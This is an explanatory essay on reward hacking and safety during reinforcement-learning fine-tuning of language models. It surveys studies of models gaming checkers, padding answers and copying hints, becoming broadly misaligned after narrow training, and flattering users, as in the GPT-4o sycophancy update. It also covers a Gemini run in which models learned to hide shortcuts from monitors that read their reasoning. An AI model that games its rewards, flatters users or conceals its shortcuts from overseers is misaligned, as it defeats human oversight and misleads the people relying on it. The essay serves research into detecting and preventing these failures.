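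The better judge solved only part of the problem. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. The better judge had applied the rubrics fairly well, but the rubrics themselves were flawed. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained model's answers became more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and relied on models as the final judges, but the gap is wide and all three judges agreed on its direction.

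In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) built tasks for which a program can compute the true reward exactly, so the final measurement did not rely on a judge. When trained against a deliberately weakened checker, the model learned to pad its answers. The checker's score rose to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Automatic checks can also pass answers that miss the intended task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), models had to infer a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. The checker tested only whether the output classified the given examples correctly. Models trained on automatically checked rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, did not. The models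 differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that the training method caused the behavior.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which reward and correctness diverged. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace a row of digits according to rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

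That starting mixture contains far more exploits than a typical pretrained model would produce. In simulations with simpler policies, correctness improved throughout when exploits made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the beginning when they made up 50%.

### What training logs can reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect exploits from the training record. Two cases can have the same prompts, checker and initial model, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are exploits in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the logged rewards, gradients, probabilities and KL divergences have the same distribution. An alarm based only on these records must therefore go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no penalty computed from only the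 policy and the checker can guarantee fewer exploits without also reducing correct answers.

In the three-response example, the measured reward and KL columns would be exactly the same if exploits were worth +1 to the developers instead of −1. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly shows that, for an idealised policy, the coefficient of the reference penalty determines the KL divergence however badly the measured reward distorts the intended one. In this idealised case, reward errors on the highest-scoring responses do most of the damage, because training moves the most probability to those responses.

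Measured reward can rise while accuracy falls even when the logged KL is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal questions in which the measured reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL never exceeded 0.0073 nats. If that figure covered whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy between the two checkpoints to about 8 percentage points on the same prompts, half the fall that occurred, so the log probably recorded a per-token average.

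Some signals from the model's own probabilities track quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. When the two sets of probabilities stopped getting closer, the outside judges' scores had usually stopped improving too, and the signal and the scores always peaked within 100 steps of each other. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which covers every possible way a checker might be wrong. The signal worked for the kinds of error in these four runs, and a developer would need independent judgements to know whether it works for other kinds.

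### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* models the measured reward as $U=V+X$, the intended value $V$ plus an error $X$. Whether a KL penalty can control the error depends on how quickly large rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every $c>0$, the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-cx}$.

For a heavy-tailed reward, the paper proves that a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected reward while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily small. The construction raises the probability of responses with a reward above a high threshold $t$ to $10/t$, so that they contribute at least 10 to the average reward. If the original model exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 nats at a million, with just as large a reward gain. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$,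 the same change produces a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

In the second case, the new policy behaves like the original in all but one response out of 100,000, so the intended value hardly changes if the extreme rewards come from errors. The KL penalty has kept the policy close to the original, but the developers have gained nothing. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find one and is more likely, according to the paper, to increase both reward and KL divergence.

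If the error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the intended value $V$, more optimisation always raises the average of $V$, because reweighting responses by $e^{\lambda U}$ is then the same as reweighting $V$ by $e^{\lambda V}$ and $X$ by $e^{\lambda X}$ separately. If $V$ and $X$ are normally distributed with equal variance, exactly half of any rise in the measured reward $U$ comes from $V$. If $V$ has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty coefficient goes to zero.

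To find out which case applies, *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal, and so were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found none worth exploiting, because producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

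This is reasonable evidence that these two models have light tails on ordinary text. A developer could repeat the test on another reward model, though no sample reaches the far tail. Independence is harder to check, because doing so requires knowing the intended value of high-scoring responses. The paper concedes that independence seems to fail in practice, and uses this to explain why gold scores fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues even though reward models appear to have light tails. Independence also fails in the three-response example, where the exploit has both the largest error and the lowest intended value.

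A reward between 0 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed, so the theorem does not apply to pass-or-fail checks or rubrics. The rubric experiments and the digit task show that models can still game such rewards. Clipping an unbounded reward can also create an error. For example, if a trading program's reward is clipped at a fixed lower limit, losses beyond that limit do not reduce the reward any further.

### A lower limit on the intended outcome

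Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on the quantity that developers care about. They assume that the measured and intended rewards have a positive correlation $r$ over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. (This excludes a measured reward that is the intended one with its sign reversed.) With $\Delta$ for a change from the base policy and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation under it,

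$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{intended}}}{\sigma_{\text{intended}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{measured}}}{\sigma_{\text{measured}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's, taken over responses sampled from the new policy, minus 1. KL divergence averages the natural logarithm of the same ratio. A response that has become a thousand times as likely therefore enters the first average as 1,000 and the second as about 6.9.

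In the three-response example, $r$ is 0.84 and the lower bound on intended value is surprisingly tight. At λ = 5 the bound is 0.53 and the true value is 0.55. At λ = 10 the bound is −0.33 and the true value is −0.29. The policy that maximises the bound gives 93% correct answers and 7% exploits. Its measured reward is 0.63, about the same as at λ = 5, but its intended value is 0.86, with a lower bound of 0.69.

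A developer can estimate $r$ by having people judge a sample of the base policy's responses, so this assumption is easier to test than independence of the error. But the estimate can be badly wrong when exploits are rare. In the example, the two scores agree perfectly if only correct and wrong answers are counted. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no exploits, and the estimated correlation is then 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

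The bound also weakens quickly with distance, because $\chi^2$ is always at least $e^K-1$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. With $r=0.9$, the square-root term subtracts at least 0.6 standard deviations at 1 nat, 3.4 at 4.1 nats and 65 at 10 nats. Few rewards could rise by 65 standard deviations, so the bound soon stops being useful for long responses.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind in five settings. In one, a policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the measured reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Each slightly smaller dose looked harmless, but together they gradually pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in action probabilities did not capture this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised changes in the policy's occupancy, which is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. On the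 intended reward, in thousands, the base policy scored −72.6, and training without a penalty lowered the score to −599. Training with the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the intended reward itself.

For a language model that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the only choice left is the divergence. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. These scores overstate how well every method would do in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each method's coefficient using the intended reward, which a developer usually cannot measure. An agent that works over many turns is more like the insulin task, so limits on occupancy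 may matter more for such agents.

### Stopping before the outcome gets worse

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a safe point at which to stop optimising in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They used tasks small enough to list every situation and action, such as finding a way through a grid. The intended reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of task, reward and amount of optimisation.

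Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why training on the measured reward can eventually lower the intended one. The expected numbers of visits to each combination of situation and action form a vector. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the expected reward. Training moves the vector in the direction of the measured reward until it reaches an edge of what is possible, for example because an action's probability has fallen to zero. The vector then moves along the edge, at a growing angle to the measured reward. If the directions of the measured and intended rewards are at most $\theta$ degrees apart, a step at an angle of up to $90-\theta$ degrees from the measured reward cannot lower the intended one, so training can continue safely until the angle exceeds that. In the paper's tests, stopping by such a rule prevented every fall in the intended reward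 but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average.

The rule needs an upper limit on $\theta$, which a developer cannot establish for a language model. The angle gives every possible action equal weight, however rarely the model takes it. In the three-response example, the angle is 113 degrees even though the correlation under the base policy is 0.84, so the rule would forbid even the first step. To limit the angle for text, a developer would have to account for every exploit that any sequence of tokens could contain.

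### Adding information about correctness

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. They suspected that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the measured reward, where a small change in the answer loses most of the score. Their method outperformed a KL penalty whether the rewards came from a learned reward model, rules for mathematics problems or a language model acting as judge. The supporting theory assumes that similar answers have similar intended rewards, which a developer could test only by judging answers near the highest-scoring ones. It also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas tokens are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues note that the method may not prevent exploits on broad peaks.

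Moya and colleagues instead get the missing information by having an auditor check some of the accepted answers. Each update includes a correction that makes the exploits found there less likely without slowing the rise in the pass rate. On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness on test prompts to 97.2%, compared with 2.2% for plain GRPO, and auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2%.

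The proof assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy produces and the checker never rejects a correct answer. Auditing a quarter was enough here because all the exploits came from copying the hint, so lowering the probability of some lowered the rest. A developer can test both assumptions by auditing more samples, including rejected ones, but would almost certainly miss an exploit that occurs once in a million responses. The method also depends on auditors recognising bad answers that the checker has passed, which becomes harder as models take on work that people cannot easily judge.

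## Safety behaviour after small shifts and coding faults

An auditor can correct a reward only for the prompts that occur in training. A model trained only on mathematics problems never receives a request for help with a crime, so it gets no reward for refusing one. A KL divergence logged on those problems doesn't measure how much the model's responses to such requests have changed. Only experiments can show whether a small shift on the training prompts leaves safety behaviour intact on other prompts.

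### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws, with no comment or warning. The model learned by imitating these answers, without a reward. Afterwards it wrote insecure code in more than 80% of held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to programming, whereas the original model never did. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

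These rates depend heavily on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate in the original experiments was only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the assistant's answers matters more than their content. If so, a limit on how far the model moves when it writes code is poorly suited to the problem, since both versions of the insecure dataset contain the same code.

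Stopping training early was not a simple remedy either. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the coding behaviour began to change before signs of misalignment appeared at around 40 training steps, but both the change and the misalignment then kept growing.

Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite studies in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit their rewards, both on harmless tasks and in production training. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned eight open models by imitation on thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaves on 10% of items before training and 55% afterwards scores 0.45/0.90, or 0.5.

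Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. Domingues and colleagues trained only small matrices added to each network, and in Qwen3.8-27B these matrices modified the attention layers in only 16 of 64 places. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception. The eight questions from the original experiments did not detect some changes. After training on the insecure-code dataset, the models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but an average discrimination score of 0.18.

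Small properties of the data can also change the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Emergent misalignment has appeared in too many models to be an accident of one dataset, but its rate in one experiment is weak evidence of its rate in another.

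### KL penalties as a defence

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested an obvious defence, a penalty on distance from the original model, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the KL divergence on the narrow training data and added it to the loss with a coefficient of 0.1. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the training domain. Before training, 0.08% of answers to general questions were misaligned.

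| Harmful training data | General, no penalty | General, with KL | In domain, no penalty | In domain, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the general misalignment but only 31% to 62% of the narrow kind, so it did more than slow all learning. Still, every rate on general questions stayed well above 0.08%. By the coin inequality, a rise from 0.08% to 2.2% requires a KL divergence of only 0.05 nats per response on those questions. Even the rise to 25.3% requires only 1.2 nats, or 0.006 nats per token in a 200-token answer. The actual divergences may have been much larger, but a developer could easily dismiss a per-token figure that small as negligible.

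How much the penalty impaired learning depended on the task. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. Models given ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of these, and models fine-tuned with the penalty solved at most 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the score was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a small reinforcement-learning test on grade-school mathematics, GRPO raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one.

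The complete failure on the algebra problems is surprising. Suppose the original model gives the new meaning of a sign a probability of 0.1%. If the program averages the loss and the penalty over tokens in the same way, learning the new meaning fully would lower the ordinary loss on that token by 6.9 and add about 0.7 in penalty, so the model should still learn it. The result may therefore depend on how the code scales the penalty. Most of these scores also come from single runs.

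It also matters which prompts are used to measure KL divergence. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) let the model change freely on medical questions but penalised its KL divergence on questions from other fields. According to the team's forum post, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

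A penalty can separate a narrow change from a broad one if developers measure the distance on the behaviour they want to protect. They must identify that behaviour in advance and include prompts that represent it. *Selective Generalization* found that a KL penalty gave one of the best trade-offs between learning a task and staying aligned, though no method avoided the trade-off.

When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the model became broadly misaligned again. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but gave them once the researchers scaled up the weight changes from training. The weak penalty had weakened the tendency towards misalignment enough to hide it, but had not removed it.

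Their explanation is that broad misalignment is the easier solution. It fits the training data better with a smaller change to the weights, and random disturbances damage it less. A commenter on the post suggests that this is because a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions, unlike one that gives it everywhere, must first classify the question as medical. Any uncertainty in that classification lowers the probability of the bad answer. This reason is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

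*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence that the direction of a change inside the network matters. Its experiments identified a few directions in the network's internal activity that four unrelated harmful datasets had in common. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight gradient left the rate at 26.6%. A limit on the size of an update doesn't distinguish between these directions and any others.

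### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results from a different defence, mixing harmless examples into the training data. They chose examples that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model. Adding 5% of such data cut general misalignment by 94% on average without impairing learning of the narrow task.

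However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not reliably remove the problem either.

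KL penalties may or may not have the same weakness, since Dubiński and colleagues did not test them. An average KL could easily stay low despite such a change if few of the measured prompts contain the trigger. Kaczér and colleagues selected data more carefully than random mixing does, but they did not search for triggers of this kind.

### Refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can cause a separate problem by making models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Domingues and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which this happened, sometimes after training on only a small amount of harmless data. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will keep refusing such requests just because its new training data are harmless.

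Emergent misalignment can occur without a loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment. A test of refusals would therefore have missed much of the damage from the insecure code, and the eight general questions would have missed much of the damage to refusals.

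Kaczér and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on the harmless versions of their four datasets. Secure code raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.08% to 1.3%, while the other three datasets left it at 0.3% or less. Domingues and colleagues trained models on harmful data, and the average change in refusal rate ranged from a fall of 6.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.8, depending on the model. A rise in refusals is not necessarily an improvement, because these models often also became less coherent and more deceptive.

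### Forgetting and distance on the new task

There is also evidence that staying close to the original model protects other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models, some by imitation and others by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had forgotten less.

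The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 80% for total variation distance and 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. For the language models, it explained 71%. The divergence is useful because a developer can measure it without knowing which earlier abilities are at risk.

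Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether distance or the training method was responsible for the reduced forgetting. In the image experiment, they worked out which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, they compared methods with and without penalties for wrong answers. On-policy methods, which train the model on its own samples, moved it less for the same accuracy, whether or not they penalised wrong answers.

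Training a model on its own samples keeps it close to the original model, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training strengthens all correct samples equally, the model ends up giving the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%, which is 0.92 nats from the original. If it instead learns to imitate people who supply only the second answer, it ends up 2.3 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct policy closest to the original.

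In this ideal case, the guarantee for rare outputs is stronger than the KL figure alone would give. Every accepted response becomes more likely by the same factor, 1 divided by the original pass rate. With a pass rate of 40%, no response becomes more than 2.5 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million bad output that the checker accepts rises to 2.5 in a million. With a pass rate of 1%, it rises to one in 10,000. But real training may not reach this policy, and the limit covers only the training prompts.

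The theorem also measures KL in the opposite direction from the best predictor, though in the image experiment the two directions did almost equally well. More seriously for safety, the benchmarks measured general abilities and truthfulness, not refusals or responses to harmful requests. The emergent-misalignment experiments partly address this. In the forum post by Soligo and colleagues, the broadly misaligned model was about twice as far from the original as the narrow one, even on medical questions, so distance on the new task was some indication of damage elsewhere. But both models gave bad medical advice at similar rates, and nobody knows a KL value below which the broad damage would be absent.

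### Training against rare bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble removing rare bad outputs because it directly lowers a response's probability only when it samples that response. At the 8,192 responses per iteration reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, a one-in-a-million output would appear about once every 122 iterations. Average reward also barely shows whether such an output has been removed. If it scores 0 and everything else scores 1, removing it raises the average by 0.000001.

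Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, introduced a method called RePULSe to find these outputs and train against them. A second language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores badly but that the main model could plausibly produce. Its target distribution is

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta R(y)}$$

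This resembles the ideal policy under a reference penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. If ordinary responses score 1 and bad ones 0, $\beta=10$ raises a bad response's share of the samples from one in a million to about 2.2%. The main model then trains on its own samples and those based on the second model at the same time. Training on its own samples keeps the average reward high, and training on the others teaches it which bad responses to make less likely.

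Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on a very small language model, using one prompt and responses of at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the total probability of offensive outputs exactly. PPO and a version of REINFORCE reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. In further experiments, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs, and made the model more resistant to adversarial prompts.

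RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update because it draws two sets of samples. It also relies on the reward model to identify bad outputs. The second model learns to avoid high-reward responses, so RePULSe would not find a bad response that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

### A flipped sign in the reward

Ziegler and colleagues report that they introduced a bug while reorganising the code they used to train GPT-2 to continue stories. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards the worst-rated text while still holding it close to natural language.

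Raters were instructed to give very low scores to sexually explicit continuations. The model therefore soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, no matter how innocent the story's opening was.

PPO's clipping could not have caught this fault, because it allows small steps towards either good or bad text. Each update could have raised the quantity the program was maximising, as an improvement theorem requires.

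The reference penalty made the result worse in one respect by keeping the text fluent. A much tighter penalty could have limited the damage. If the original model wrote an explicit continuation one time in a thousand, a KL limit of 0.014 nats would have kept the rate below 1%. But Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in their sentiment task, and the tighter limit would have prevented most of the change they wanted.

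Ziegler and colleagues noticed the fault only after training had finished, because they were asleep while it ran. The people rating the samples could have seen the problem earlier but had no way to act on it. The researchers suggest giving raters a way to stop the run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt a production line.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a more recent fault. A Google training run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

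Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

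A developer who relied on reading the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, although it comes from one small run.

A step constraint would not have stopped the change, since the model could learn to leave out a few words over many small updates. A reference penalty could have slowed it. But among responses that take a shortcut, raising the share that don't mention it from 11.2% to 36.4% requires a KL divergence of only 0.22 nats, and a penalty loose enough for useful learning would probably have allowed that.

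Google found the change by comparing what the solutions did with what the model wrote in its reasoning. This requires a way to recognise shortcuts from the solutions alone. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The third fault reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

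In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following month, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked helpful. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The fault therefore lay in the choice and weighting of rewards, and the code may have worked as intended.

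For that reason, a step constraint would not have helped. A reference penalty could in principle have limited the change, but flattery was not rare in the original model's output. If 10% of its answers were flattering, raising the share to 50% would take a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats. OpenAI's account does not give the KL divergence of the update or describe any limit on it.

The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The sycophancy became clear once the public began to use it. OpenAI has since said that it will let such concerns block a release even when other measurements look good.
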